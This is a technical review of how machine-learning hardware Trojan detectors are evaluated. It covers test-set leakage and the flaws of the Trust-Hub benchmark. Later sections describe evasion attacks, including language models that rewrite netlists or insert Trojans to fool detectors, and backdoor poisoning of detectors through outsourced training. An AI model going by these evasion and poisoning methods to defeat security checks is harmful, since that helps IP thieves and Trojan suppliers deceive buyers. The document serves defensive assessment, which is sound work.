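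Correctly judging whether a netlist contained a Trojan earned two points. For an infected netlist, the organisers added the F1 score for identifying the Trojan's gates, so the maximum was three. F1 avoids the problem in the base-rate example because a program that flags too many gates loses precision.

Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu (2026), in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, tackled the contest without machine learning. They studied the code of the ten Trojans and found that synthesis changed the individual gates but left a recognisable overall structure. Their program, LoRD, searches for those structures with nine hand-written rules, one of which covers two similar types of Trojan. For example, one Trojan leaks a key by mixing it with a stream of pseudo-random bits. To detect it, LoRD searches for a chain of registers with a feedback loop, which generates the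 stream, and then for XOR gates that combine the end of the chain with other data.

LoRD averaged 2.957 on the 40 infected netlists, which means it detected all of them and located their Trojan gates with an average F1 score of 0.957. It processed all 60 netlists in under a minute.

| | F1 score for locating Trojan gates | Clean netlists passed |
|---|---|---|
| LoRD | 0.957 | 95% |
| Top five teams, average | 0.886 | 70% |
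| BERT-based model | 0.254 | Not tested |

The organisers published only an average for the top five teams on infected netlists. LoRD beat that average but may not have beaten the winner. It also had the advantage that interim results had already revealed which of the hidden netlists were infected, although Nader Tehrani and colleagues say that they set their thresholds on the public examples and did not change them afterwards. Several rules also rely on wires from the same group sharing part of a name. They did in the contest, but a supplier hiding a Trojan could deliver a netlist with meaningless names.

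The BERT-based model is a weak representative of machine learning. BERT is a language model from 2018, and Nader Tehrani and colleagues trained a small version of it to process the logic feeding each gate as a sentence. They trained a separate model for each of four groups of Trojans and used the one that matched each test netlist's group. Even with that help, the approach found 83% of the Trojan gates, but only about 20% of the gates it flagged belonged to Trojans. They partly blame the small number of training examples, and point out that the models classified gates one at a time when the task was to find the boundary of a whole Trojan. A graph neural network with more data might have done much better.

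The results on clean netlists matter most to a buyer. The top five teams wrongly flagged 30% of them on average, in a contest where they knew every type of Trojan in advance. LoRD made one mistake in 20, on a netlist that every team also got wrong. Twenty netlists are too few to establish a false-alarm rate for commercial blocks.

The main objection to LoRD is that its rules describe only ten known Trojans. The rules tolerate some variation, such as different constants or wider signals, but a Trojan with a new structure would match none of them, and LoRD would report the netlist as clean. Yasaei, Chen and colleagues recount how new Trojans defeated earlier detection methods. UCI flagged circuitry that stayed unused during testing, until other researchers designed Trojans that avoided that definition. FANCI then caught those Trojans by measuring how little influence some inputs had, but a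 further generation of Trojans defeated FANCI too.

Learned detectors are supposed to escape this cycle by picking up more general signs of malicious logic. The contest could not show whether they do, because its hidden netlists used the same ten Trojan types as the public ones. A fairer comparison would leave several types out of the public examples to test which approach still finds them. An integrator can use both approaches. Rules like LoRD's take about a second per netlist and identify exactly which known Trojan they matched, so it makes sense to run them first and then have an engineer check whatever a learned detector flags.

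## Testing whether reported accuracy holds on new designs

Before testing a learned detector against attacks, an assessor should test it on new designs that nobody has altered to evade it. If it fails on those, it is unreliable even without an attack. Running the attack first can also mislead, because a detector that flags every circuit will catch every disguised Trojan and seem impossible to fool.

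### A detector that flagged everything

Gohil and colleagues ran into this problem with GNN4TJ. They tested the trained model on the circuits its developers had released, plus five clean circuits from OpenCores, a public collection of open-source designs. GNN4TJ labeled all 34 circuits infected, but only 19 contained a Trojan, so its accuracy was 55.88%. Its recall was 100%, higher than the 97% its developers had reported, so recall alone would have made the result look like a success. They saw no point in attacking such a model and left it out of their experiments.

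Nine of the 15 clean circuits came from the model's training data. Poor results on new circuits may only mean that a model has learned too little, but errors on its training examples suggest a more basic fault. The released file may not be the model that produced the published results, or the later team may have set it up differently. The retest is therefore good evidence against the released version but weaker evidence against the method.

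*PoisonedGNN* provides a second check, because it trained GNN4TJ independently and measured the accuracies of 80%, 80% and 87.5% mentioned in the previous section. The test sets contained only five, five and eight circuits. In a separate experiment, a failed defence made the model classify every circuit as clean, and its accuracy fell to 20%, 20% and 12.5%, so each test set must have contained exactly one clean circuit.

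| Base circuit | Infected | Clean | Measured accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "infected" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 4 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| PIC | 4 | 1 | 80% | 80% |
| RS232 | 7 | 1 | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The matching accuracy doesn't prove that this model also flagged every circuit, since missing one Trojan and passing the clean circuit would give the same accuracy. But the scores provide no evidence that GNN4TJ can recognise a clean design.

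### What one error does to a percentage

The AES test has only five circuits, so each one is worth 20 percentage points of accuracy. The 95% confidence interval for four correct answers out of five is about 28% to 99.5%, and for seven out of eight it is about 47% to 99.7%. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the calculation assumes independent test cases and most of the circuits are versions of one another.

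TROJAN-GUARD has a similar problem. Thorat and colleagues describe a test set of nine infected designs and two clean ones, so one missed Trojan lowers recall by 11 points. A single test on this set can't produce the reported recall of 92.30%, since the nearest possible values are 88.9% and 100%. The figure is presumably an average over several runs, which makes it steadier but doesn't add any new designs.

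A developer would need roughly 140 independent infected designs to measure a recall of about 90% to within five percentage points. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, counts 106 benchmarks in all of Trust-Hub. These benchmarks cover only 17 design classes, and 28 of the benchmarks are AES designs.

### When the host circuit is already familiar

Classifying gates instead of whole circuits gives thousands of test cases, but many of them are near-copies. The s35932 host family, for example, has three files with almost the same ordinary logic but different Trojans. In September 2026, Xiao and colleagues measured how much this reuse affects scores.

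They did not propose a new detector. They took 16 Trust-Hub netlists from five host families and described each gate with 36 features. Thirteen features concern the gate's place in the circuit, such as how many inputs it has and how far it is from a register. Sixteen record its type, and seven summarise how its signals behave in simulation. The team then trained three ordinary classifiers: logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost. They kept the features, settings and cut-off the same throughout and changed only how they separated the test data from the training data:

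- **Pooled gates:** they mixed all 49,124 gates and tested on a tenth at a time, so gates from one file fell on both sides.
- **One netlist withheld:** they tested on a complete file but left its siblings in the training data.
- **Whole family withheld:** they tested on every version of one base circuit and trained on the other four families.

| Test | Random forest: F1 | Random forest: recall | XGBoost: F1 | XGBoost: recall |
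|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled gates | 0.914 | 85% | 0.946 | 94% |
| One netlist withheld | 0.636 | 57% | 0.732 | 73% |
| Whole family withheld | 0.460 | 39% | 0.464 | 55% |

Each figure is the average of five family results. XGBoost looks like the better detector on pooled gates, but its F1 lead almost disappears on a new family.

XGBoost's false-alarm rate also rose, from 0.11% of clean gates in the pooled test to 0.74% in the family-withheld test. Across the whole collection, about 86% of flags would be correct at the pooled rates, and about 34% at the family-withheld rates.

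Changing the cut-off would not fix this. Average precision measures how well a model ranks Trojan gates above clean ones across all cut-offs, with 1 being a perfect ranking. It fell from 0.978 to 0.577 for the random forest and from 0.976 to 0.544 for XGBoost. Logistic regression started lower and fell less, from 0.778 to 0.609.

The main cause is that files in the same family contain many of the same clean gates. Four of the families have more than one version, and 46,626 of their 46,628 clean gates share a name with a gate in another version. The models never received the names, but gates with the same name usually have similar surroundings, which the features describe. In a family of three files, a random ten-way split gives each clean gate being tested about a 99% chance of having at least one copy in the training data.

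The pooled test also leaks information about the Trojans, because when the model classifies one gate of a Trojan, about nine-tenths of that Trojan's other gates are in its training data. Withholding the netlist removes that Trojan from the training data but leaves its host circuit, and withholding the whole family removes both. The random forest lost more F1 at the first step (0.278, against 0.176 at the second), while XGBoost lost more at the second (0.268, against 0.214), so both kinds of leakage seem to raise the pooled score.

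Part of the drop may come from having less training data, since withholding the s35932 family removes a third of all the gates. A pooled test with an equally small training set would separate this effect from that of testing on an unfamiliar design family, but Xiao and colleagues don't report one. They did change the random seeds, remove groups of features and drop three netlists that had needed repairs or assumptions. These changes affected the size of the gap but not its direction.

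Detection rates differ widely between families, which the averages don't show. The three classifiers found 92–100% of the Trojan gates in s15850 but 11–20% of those in s38584. In RS232, the random forest found 7% and logistic regression found 63%. A buyer can't know in advance which of these families a new block will resemble.

The 16 netlists contain 30 half-adders, cells that add two binary digits, and every one belongs to a Trojan in a single file. A model trained on these netlists could therefore learn to flag half-adders as malicious. Removing the relevant feature barely changed the scores, but the collection has no clean half-adders on which this mistake would show up, whereas a commercial arithmetic block might have hundreds.

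Five families are too few to support a general estimate. All five scored lower when withheld, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all five would change in the same direction 6.25% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵). That is the lowest probability this test can give with five families, so no result could meet the usual 5% standard. Xiao and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to this collection, which uses one cell library and no industrial designs. They also didn't test a graph neural network.

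The right split depends on where the designs come from, and it isn't always the strictest one. The test with one netlist withheld is closer to the situation of a company that regularly receives new versions of a block it already knows. The family test is more relevant to a first purchase from an unfamiliar vendor.

### What TrojanSAINT and newer detectors held back

The closest evidence for graph neural networks comes from TrojanSAINT, which did much worse under practical validation than in its "best case". Even in the practical test, Lashen and colleagues used sibling files to set the cut-off and to choose the best of six training runs, though they kept those files out of training. This gave the model some help that a buyer of an unfamiliar block, who has no labelled siblings, would not have.

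The collection had no other circuit from the same family as s15850, so the team tuned the model on three other designs picked at random. TrojanSAINT found 35% of the Trojan gates in s15850, its second-lowest rate among the 17 netlists. GNN-RE found 88% under the same conditions, so a higher score was possible. One circuit is weak evidence, but this is the only one of the 17 tests that resembles a buyer's first purchase, when no related design is available for tuning. The classifiers in the September study did best on this same family, which suggests that difficulty depends on the detector as well as the family.

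The practical average is also unfair to TrojanSAINT because it gives small netlists the same weight as ones 25 times their size. Seven of the 17 netlists are versions of RS232, with only about 215 gates each. The true-negative rate averages 67% on those seven and 97.5% on the other ten. At 97.5%, the previous section's example would have about 1,220 false alarms instead of 7,318.

Other developers have split their data differently. *An AI Architecture with the Capability to Classify and Explain Hardware Trojans* (2024) pools 52,737 gates from 15 Trust-Hub netlists and tests on a random 20% of them. The paper says that its focus is explainability and that it chose this split over testing on one netlist at a time. The split is reasonable for comparing explanations, but it makes the detection scores a poor guide to performance on new designs. Thorat and colleagues split their collection by design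 but describe no step to keep versions of the same circuit in the same set.

| Detector | Test data | Related material in training or tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GNN4TJ | All test versions of one base circuit | None from that circuit |
| TrojanSAINT, practical | One netlist | Siblings, for tuning |
| TrojanSAINT, best case | One netlist | The test netlist itself, for tuning |
| TROJAN-GUARD | About 20% of designs | Probably siblings |
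| *An AI Architecture* | 20% of gates | Other gates from the same netlists |

GNN4TJ has the strictest split in the table, and also some of the smallest test sets.

### Larger circuits and other cell libraries

Withholding a circuit family from training still means testing the detector on circuits from the same small collection. Popryho and colleagues trained three detectors on Trust-Hub and tested them on seven other designs of 30,000 to 1.78 million nodes. The designs contained harmless stand-ins for Trojans, of kinds not found in the training data.

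GNN4TJ could process only three of the seven designs. On the first, it detected rarely active signals but flagged the wrong part of the circuit. On the second, it did no better than chance among the rarest 1% of signals. The other two detectors, Netwise and NetVGE, processed all seven. NetVGE did best, with an accuracy of 49–70%, but 49% would be no better than guessing on a test with equal numbers of both answers. Neither NetVGE nor Netwise could pinpoint a trigger. Members of the same research group developed both, so the comparison is not neutral.

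Popryho and colleagues mainly blame circuit size. To connect a trigger with a distant payload, a graph neural network needs many rounds of message passing, which take too much memory on a large circuit. Cutting the circuit into pieces saves memory but can break the path between trigger and payload. This explanation is convincing for the designs that GNN4TJ couldn't process at all, but less so for the first design, which has 30,000 nodes, not many more than the AES graphs of about 20,000 nodes in Thorat and colleagues' collection. The type of Trojan changed along with the size, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Putting the new stand-ins into small circuits would help.

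A detector may also have trouble with a familiar circuit built from a different technology library. Chen, Liao and colleagues tested this on 88 Trust-Hub netlists in *Impact of Cross-standard Cell Libraries on Machine Learning based Hardware Trojan Detection*. They trained a support vector machine and a random forest on features from one library, then tested them on features from another. Recall and F1 fell by at least 12%, and the false-positive rate rose by at least 12%.

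Judging by the libraries' file names, the change appears much milder than it sounds. The names differ only in the ending, "25c" or "125c", which probably means the same set of cells at 25 °C and at 125 °C. If so, the gates and wires stayed the same and only figures such as delay and leakage power changed, so a detector that uses just gate types and connections would be unaffected. It could still be less accurate with a library that offers different gates, which Chen and colleagues didn't test.

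### Whether the benchmark Trojans would work

These scores also depend on whether Trust-Hub's Trojans resemble those an attacker would build. Krieg reviewed 83 of the 106 benchmarks against four requirements: a Trojan must do what its documentation says, do harm, stay hidden during design and testing, and survive synthesis. Only three met all four.

Many of the AES Trojans work in a simulation of the RTL but not after synthesis. AES-T800, for example, is supposed to leak the secret key after four particular inputs, but in the synthesized version the trigger switched on as soon as the circuit came out of reset. The design also has an extra output that the buyer would have to connect for the attack to work. In the RTL versions of the RS232 serial port, even the original circuit can't send data. Krieg also used a logic solver to look for inputs that would trigger the gate-level Trojans, and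 found none for most of those he tried.

He rated 15 of the 16 netlists in the family study ineffective and did not review the other, s15850. Every version of GNN4TJ's three base circuits also fails.

Krieg's standard is strict: a Trojan fails if it misses a single requirement, and he counts even extra files in the delivery against it. Thirteen of those 15 netlists fail only because the Trojan doesn't behave as documented. They still contain the Trojan's gates, so a detector that examines structure can look for those gates even if the trigger can never fire.

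The faults could still make detection too easy. In many of the gate-level benchmarks, one of the trigger's AND gates has both inputs connected to the same signal, and one of the Trojan's outputs is not connected to anything. A model could learn to recognise these wiring mistakes, which a competent attacker would avoid. Krieg did not test whether any detector has learned to do this.

A perfect score on Trust-Hub was already questionable before anyone applied graph neural networks to the collection. The new Trojans that defeated FANCI also evaded another tool, VeriTrust. Both tools had detected every Trojan in Trust-Hub, according to Haider, Jin and van Dijk (2016), who attribute the misses to the tools' focus on a small, fixed set of public examples.

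A company can't easily replace those examples with realistic Trojans, but it can measure false alarms without any Trojans. It can run the detector on blocks it designed itself and synthesized with its own library, then count the flags. Fifteen clean circuits were enough to reveal GNN4TJ's problem with false alarms. A high count would be reason enough to reject a detector, though a low count would not show that it can find a new Trojan.

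## Testing a detector against circuits altered to fool it

The tests described so far used circuits that nobody had altered to evade detection, but a thief or dishonest vendor has a strong motive to do so. An evasion attack is a change to a circuit, made after the detector is trained, that makes the detector misclassify it.

Older Trojan checks already did badly against an attacker who planned around them. *ATTRITION* (Gohil, Guo and colleagues, 2022) evaded eight published methods based on functional tests or side channels, with average success rates 47 and 211 times those of randomly inserted Trojans. None of the eight used a graph neural network, but their developers had measured success on randomly chosen Trojans, unlike those a real attacker would choose.

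### What the attacker can see and change

Most published attacks on graph neural networks in hardware security make the same assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do (the threat model). The attacker can't retrain the detector or tamper with its training data. They can submit circuits and read the detector's output, but can't see its weights (black-box access). Any altered circuit must still perform its function and be possible to manufacture.

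The attacker can also choose which altered version to use. If a detector catches 90% of altered copies, and each copy's chance of passing is independent of the others, an attacker who tries 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes (1 − 0.9²⁰). For this reason, attack papers usually count a circuit as a success if any altered version of it passes, so a "100% success rate" doesn't mean that every altered version passed.

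### Why the attacker can't simply edit the graph

Researchers who attack graph neural networks in other fields often add or delete edges. Adding a friendship to a social network breaks nothing, but the edges in a circuit are wires, so adding or deleting one can stop the circuit from working correctly.

In the five-gate full adder, deleting the edge from the second AND gate to the OR gate leaves one of the OR gate's inputs unconnected. If that input reads as 0, the carry is wrong for the two of eight possible inputs in which c is 1 and exactly one of a and b is 1. In *AttackGNN*, Gohil and colleagues show that adding an edge to a full adder can also change its function and leave two gates driving the same input, which breaks the rules of circuit design. The attacker can't edit the node features directly either, because the detector's software computes them from the netlist.

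An attacker has to preserve the circuit's function, which rules out most small edits to its graph. The attacker can still rebuild the circuit from different gates that compute the same thing, as synthesis tools do routinely, and can replace every gate in the design this way.

The attacker can also check the result more easily than the buyer can. The attacker has the original circuit, which is the golden reference the buyer lacks, and can use a logic solver to prove that the altered version is equivalent to it.

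### The first broad test

AttackGNN, from 2024, was the first evasion attack to cover several of these tools. It uses reinforcement learning to train a program, by trial and error, to choose how synthesis software should rebuild each circuit. One program, trained for 12 hours, handled all the targets.

| Target | Circuits | What counted as success | Circuits with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
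| GNN4IP (piracy) | 31 | Similarity score below 0 for a real copy | 31 |
| TrojanSAINT (Trojan gates) | 16 | Average of true-positive and true-negative rates below 50% | 16 |
| GNN-RE (sub-circuits) | 24 | 25% of gates or fewer labelled correctly | 24 |
| OMLA (logic-locking keys) | 4 | 50–55% of key bits guessed correctly | 4 |

The last two targets are mainly useful to a thief, so fooling them protects the design's owner. The paper's summary also lists 100% success against GNN4TJ, but Gohil and colleagues never attacked that model, for the reason given in the previous section.

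The criterion for fooling GNN4IP is demanding, because a copy that scores below 0 would escape detection at any threshold of 0 or higher. Most of the successful copies scored well below 0. Gohil and colleagues also started from circuits in GNN4IP's training data, which a model should recognise more easily than new ones.

The TrojanSAINT criterion is harder to interpret. If the two rates average less than 50%, the detector flags a larger share of the clean gates than of the Trojan gates. For example, it might flag 30% of the Trojan gates and 35% of the clean ones, for an average of 47.5%. An engineer would then do better by picking gates at random. But if the detector flagged nothing, the ideal outcome for an attacker, it would score exactly 50% and the attack would not count as a success. Every attack that does count therefore leaves some false alarms, possibly many, and a cautious buyer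 might reject such a block without finding the Trojan.

Some of the 16 circuits may also have scored close to the threshold before they were altered. In the practical validation by Lashen and colleagues, TrojanSAINT found only 13% of the Trojan gates in one version of s38584. If it correctly classified 97.5% of the clean gates, as was typical for the larger netlists, its score was about 55% before anyone altered the circuit. The average score across all circuits was about 81%, so most scores probably dropped much further.

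Gohil and colleagues added a case study with a larger circuit, an AES encryption core containing a Trojan that leaks the secret key. Ten altered versions brought TrojanSAINT's score to 50% or lower. The Trojan activates only after 2^128 encryptions, which would take about 10^22 years at a billion a second, so nobody could use it to steal a key. It is still a fair test of whether the detector recognises the Trojan's gates.

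### Making unrelated designs look copied

An altered circuit can also cause a false accusation. Gohil and colleagues altered two unrelated processors, Stanford's MIPS and Google's IBEX, and compared each altered version with the other processor. After an hour of training, they had more than 100 altered versions of each processor that GNN4IP classified as pirated from the other.

The criterion here is lenient because any score above 0 counted as a match. A score of 0.1 would be a match at that threshold but not at 0.5. Gohil and colleagues call the size of the scores alarming, so some were probably much higher, but the case study gives no score for the two processors before they were altered. *LLMPirate* (Gohil, DeLorenzo and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that GNN4IP gave a similarity of 0.97 to a GPS module and a different processor, both unaltered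 and each with more than 150,000 gates. The model may therefore rate large netlists as alike, in which case the attack contributed little to some of the MIPS and IBEX matches.

Either explanation is bad for an owner who wants to rely on a match. Before acting on a match, an assessor should at least score the suspect design against several unrelated designs of similar size and confirm that the owner's reference netlist is the version the owner shipped.

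### NetDeTox and the price of evasion

AttackGNN evades detection by rebuilding a circuit from unsuitable gates, which makes the chip bigger and the theft less profitable. *NetDeTox* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce this growth by changing selected parts of a netlist instead of the whole design. A language model plans the changes, and reinforcement learning chooses where to make them.

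Wang and colleagues ran the attack on the same 31 circuits with six different language models. In 168 of the 186 cases (90.3%), the altered copy scored 0 or below on GNN4IP. One copy scored −0.991, while genuinely different netlists averaged −0.16 in the original GNN4IP study, so a very low score doesn't show that a design is original. They also attacked GNN-RE and OMLA, but they didn't test any Trojan detectors.

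The paper reports that chip area shrank in 41.9% of all cases, but its own area figures show a reduction in 47 of 186 cases (25.3%). The 41.9% matches the share of circuits that shrank with at least one of the six language models (13 of 31). Twelve of those 13 are versions of a single circuit, c880. The averages below come from the same area figures, which include AttackGNN's results for comparison.

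| Base circuit | Versions | AttackGNN: average area change | NetDeTox: average area change | NetDeTox: average of the smallest result for each version | Cases that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c432 | 10 | +103% | +97% | +34% | 0 of 60 |
| c499 | 9 | +86% | +88% | +58% | 1 of 54 |
| c880 | 12 | +11% | −2% | −7% | 46 of 72 |

On average, then, NetDeTox saved little or nothing on c432 and c499. An attacker would keep the smallest copy that passes, so the fifth column is closer to the real size overhead, though a few of the copies in that column may be among the 18 that failed. For c880, the overhead is roughly zero.

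The c880 result may be partly due to the test data. The 12 versions of c880 are already obfuscated and have 430 to 779 gates, whereas the plain circuit has fewer than 400. Some of the area that NetDeTox removed could be padding that an efficient commercial block wouldn't contain. But the c432 versions are also padded, and all of them grew, so padding can't be the whole explanation. The type of gate also matters. The c499 circuit consists largely of XOR gates, which take several simpler gates to replace, and LLMPirate's overheads were also highest on it.

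Altering a circuit can affect its speed and power as well as its area, but Wang and colleagues did not compare speed or power. In *LLMPirate*, Gohil and colleagues found that the longest path through the altered circuits, which limits clock speed, grew by about 20%, and the number of gates by about 50%. *NetDeTox* puts LLMPirate's gate increase at more than 200% without explaining the difference. NetDeTox's own gate counts rose by between 81% and 138% on average, depending on the language model, which is less than its figure for LLMPirate but more than the figure LLMPirate reports.

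Even a large overhead may not deter a thief. If a stolen block takes up 5% of a chip and doubles in size, the whole chip grows by about 5%. A company that has avoided years of development might accept that, unless the chip has to compete on cost or battery life. Overhead therefore deters evasion only for some circuits and markets, and an owner cannot know in advance whether it will protect a particular block. The overhead of hiding a Trojan is less clear, because NetDeTox's comparison covers only piracy detection, sub-circuit labelling and key guessing.

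### Limiting queries and withholding scores

Another objection is that these attacks assume the attacker can query the detector freely. A company that runs a detector in-house can refuse outside queries, and a vendor that offers one as a service can limit them. MOSS, a widely used tool for comparing software code, limits each user to 100 queries a day.

Such a limit on queries would have slowed AttackGNN. Wang and colleagues report that NetDeTox needed up to 273 times fewer queries than AttackGNN on GNN4IP. That implies about 2,500 queries for AttackGNN, which would take 25 days at MOSS's rate. But NetDeTox averaged only 9 to 24 queries, depending on the language model, and a limit low enough to stop it would also inconvenience an honest customer with a few dozen blocks to check.

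NetDeTox also relies on the detector returning a real-valued score, such as 0.43, to tell whether the latest change helped. A vendor could return only "pirated" or "not pirated", but nobody has published how well NetDeTox works without a score. Withholding the score would do less against AttackGNN, which learned from GNN4IP's yes-or-no verdict alone.

Both measures also depend on the attacker having no other copy of the detector. The code for GNN4IP and TrojanSAINT is public, and Gohil and colleagues downloaded it for their experiments. A company that uses a published model unchanged gains nothing from guarding its own copy. If it retrains the model on private data, a circuit altered to fool the public version may not fool the private one. The attacks in these papers queried each target directly, so the results don't show how often a circuit that fools one version would also fool the other.

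### Small circuits

Critics can fairly say that the attacks succeeded on toy problems. The 31 circuits in the GNN4IP tests are versions of only three small base circuits, so a result of 31 out of 31 is closer to three pieces of evidence than to 31. Similarly, seven of the 16 TrojanSAINT netlists are versions of one serial port.

Results on larger designs are mixed. Of the eight language models that Gohil and colleagues tried in LLMPirate, seven produced versions of the 17,000-gate IBEX processor that evaded GNN4IP. GNN4IP flagged every altered copy of the two designs with more than 150,000 gates, but it also scored the two unaltered originals as 0.97 similar to each other. It would probably have flagged almost any pair of designs that size, which is why it caught the copies.

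The detectors' developers measured accuracy on the same kind of small benchmark circuits that were used in the attacks. If c432 is too small for the attack on it to matter, then much of the evidence that GNN4IP works on netlists must be dismissed too. Neither the accuracy of these detectors nor their vulnerability is well established for large commercial blocks.

### Which claims still hold

Yasaei and colleagues said that GNN4IP, unlike a watermark, was not vulnerable to removal, masking or forging. The claim about masking no longer holds, because two research groups have made copies that work the same as the originals but that GNN4IP scores as unrelated. They used circuits from the same collection on which GNN4IP had recognised every obfuscated copy. With its best settings, LLMPirate got all 32 of its test netlists past GNN4IP, and the two weakest of its eight language models got 10 and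 11 past it. The processor test is weaker evidence against the claim about forging.

The original accuracy figures still measure how well GNN4IP recognises copies that a thief resynthesized or obfuscated by ordinary means, without trying to fool this kind of tool. Many thieves may do no more than that. A high score is still a reason to investigate, at least for small designs, but a low score is no longer evidence that two designs are independent.

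Conventional similarity tools offer little extra protection. LLMPirate's altered netlists also evaded MOSS and JPlag, which compare code as text. Of the 32 netlists, 26 evaded a third text tool, SIM, although the paper's abstract claims success on every circuit with every tool. SIM doesn't support Verilog and tends to give high scores to any pair of netlists, so the six it caught may not show that it is better at detecting copies.

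The evidence on Trojans covers fewer detectors. TrojanSAINT's published rates apply only to unaltered circuits, and one research group has shown that they collapse on circuits altered to evade it. None of these attacks targeted TROJAN-GUARD, TrojanLoC or the adaptive network from November 2026, so the robustness of those three is unknown. Their high scores on unaltered benchmarks aren't evidence of robustness, since TrojanSAINT had high scores too.

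### The one detector strengthened before the attack

AttackGNN, NetDeTox and LLMPirate all attacked detectors that had no defence against altered circuits. Gohil and colleagues discuss possible defences, such as adding altered circuits to the training data, but tested none. These results therefore show how weak an undefended detector is, but not how much a defence would help.

Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanGYM*, come closest to testing one. They rebuilt GNN4TJ with a more reliable way of reading Verilog and trained it on 884 clean designs and 3,536 designs with Trojans written by a language model. The original was trained on 23. The new version runs four separate models on each design and flags the design if any of them detects a Trojan. On 14 infected designs from an earlier attack, the original detected no Trojans and the new version detected seven.

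Sreekumar and colleagues then had four language models insert Trojans into the RTL of four designs and revise them in response to the detector's output. The infected design evaded the detector in 23 of 64 cases (36%). Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 11 of 16 cases (69%), and the other three models in four of 16 each. Given this large gap, newer models could well do better.

The paper presents the remaining 64% as the detection rate, but that figure includes designs that didn't compile or failed their functional tests, about 40% of the total. Roughly 60% of the working designs evaded the detector. Of Claude Opus 4.5's 12 working designs, 11 did.

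The strengthened detector also has no reported false-alarm rate. Flagging a design whenever any of four models flags it will catch more Trojans, but it will also flag more clean designs, and the original GNN4TJ had flagged every clean circuit in the earlier retest. Without results on clean designs, a buyer can't tell how much of the improvement comes from recognising Trojans and how much from raising more alarms.

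## Checking that the detector itself was not tampered with

The attacks in the previous section changed only the circuit. In a poisoning attack, also called a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the detector's training so that the finished model passes any circuit containing a secret pattern. The attacker wants the model to classify all other circuits normally, so that its owner notices nothing.

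### Why the acceptance test misses it

*PoisonedGNN* considers an integrator that hires a cloud service to train a Trojan detector. The integrator sends the service its labelled training circuits and a description of the model, such as the number of layers, and the service returns the trained weights. The integrator doesn't fully trust the service, so it tests the model on circuits it kept back and accepts it only if the accuracy reaches a target. That target might come from the service contract, the integrator's own requirements or a simpler model that it trained itself.

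A dishonest service adds a backdoor pattern to some of the training circuits and labels those circuits clean, even the infected ones. The model learns to associate the pattern with the "clean" label. The integrator's test circuits don't contain the pattern, so they can't reveal the problem, however many are used. Testing a chip for a Trojan with a rare trigger is difficult for much the same reason. Unlike a Trojan trigger, the backdoor pattern does nothing on the chip and affects only the detector's verdict.

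A detector trained in-house can still be compromised if its training circuits come from outside. Most Trojan detectors are trained on the Trust-Hub collection, so an altered copy could affect several of them at once.

Poisoning also requires someone to submit a circuit containing the pattern. In *PoisonedGNN*, the submitter is an IP vendor selling an infected block in the Trojan scenario, and a foundry or end user with a stolen design in the piracy scenario. The submitter and the trainer either work together or are the same party.

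| | Evasion attack | Poisoning attack |
|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | After training | Before or during training, then again when submitting a circuit |
| Access needed | Queries to the detector | The training data or the training process |
| Work for each new circuit | Search for a version that passes | Add the known pattern |
| Effect of limiting queries | May slow the attack | None once the model has learned the pattern |
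| Effect of training in-house on trusted circuits | Little, if the attacker can still query the model | Prevents the attack |

Poisoning therefore requires much more access than evasion, but an attacker who has it can reuse the same pattern on one circuit after another.

### Hiding copied designs from GNN4IP

The clearest results are for piracy detection. *PoisonedGNN* tampered with the training of GNN4IP on the 74 released netlists. When the pattern was 20% of the size of the original circuit and 20% of the training data was altered, the model passed every copy containing the pattern, an attack success rate of 100%. It still classified every unaltered test pair correctly, so an acceptance test would not have revealed the tampering.

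Smaller patterns needed more altered data. With a pattern of 2%, the success rate was 67% when 10% of the training data was altered and 100% when 60% was altered. A training service could alter that much because it controls all the data, but an outsider who contributes a few circuits to a shared collection could not.

Reducing the share of data used for training from 80% to 70% or 60% barely changed the results. However, every pair still came from the same three small base circuits, so this doesn't show how the attack would work on a commercial design.

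### Hiding Trojans from GNN4TJ

The GNN4TJ experiments used even less data. Each of the three datasets had 29 circuits, with five or eight reserved for testing, and the smallest share of the training data that the researchers could alter was 15%, or four circuits. Patterns at least 30% of the original circuit's size always succeeded. For patterns 20% of its size, the published averages imply a success rate of about 60% when 15% of the training circuits were altered, and 96% when 25% were.

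Many of these tampered models would have failed an acceptance test because their accuracy on unaltered circuits was too low. It averaged 57% with the smallest patterns and 78% with the largest, compared with 82.5% for the untampered detector across the three datasets. The largest patterns were half the size of the original circuit, which for AES means about 7,000 extra nodes in the graph. An engineer reading the code might well question the additions, although *PoisonedGNN* rightly points out that a buyer doesn't know how big a purchased block should be.

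Alrahis and Sinanoglu used an attack called BadGNN to try to preserve the detector's accuracy. They left the normal detector intact and added a second model that overrides the detector's output when the pattern is present. Half of the second model's training circuits contained the pattern.

| Base circuit | Untampered accuracy | 20% pattern: accuracy on unaltered circuits | 20% pattern: attack success | 50% pattern: accuracy on unaltered circuits | 50% pattern: attack success |
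|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES | 80% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| PIC | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| RS232 | 87.5% | 75% | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% |

With the larger pattern, the tampered detector was as accurate as the original and classified every circuit containing the pattern as clean. Only 15 of those circuits were infected, and all 15 were versions of three designs. Even if they were independent, this result would be compatible with a true success rate for the attack as low as 78%.

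The high accuracy is also weak evidence that the detector works, because each test set contains only one clean circuit. A program that called every unaltered circuit infected would score just as well. If it also answered "clean" whenever the pattern was present, it would reproduce all the results for the 50% pattern without being able to recognise any Trojans. The experiment therefore shows that a pattern can control the verdict, but not that a detector with a backdoor can still recognise Trojans. The GNN4IP experiment is better evidence that a detector with a backdoor can still work, because the tampered model could still distinguish copied circuits from different ones.

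BadGNN also suggests an easy check for a buyer who ordered one two-layer network, which is to make sure that the delivered software doesn't contain a second network. The check wouldn't reveal a single network trained on altered data, because that network has the expected structure and differs only in its weights.

### A newer attack with less altered data

*GRAFT*, from June 2026, reports attack success rates close to 100% against GNN4IP and 98–100% against GNN4TJ after altering 5–15% of the training data. It uses the same small datasets as *PoisonedGNN* and averages results over five runs. For GNN4TJ, 5% of the training data is about one circuit. If these success rates hold on larger collections, a buyer would have to check nearly every outside circuit it uses for training.

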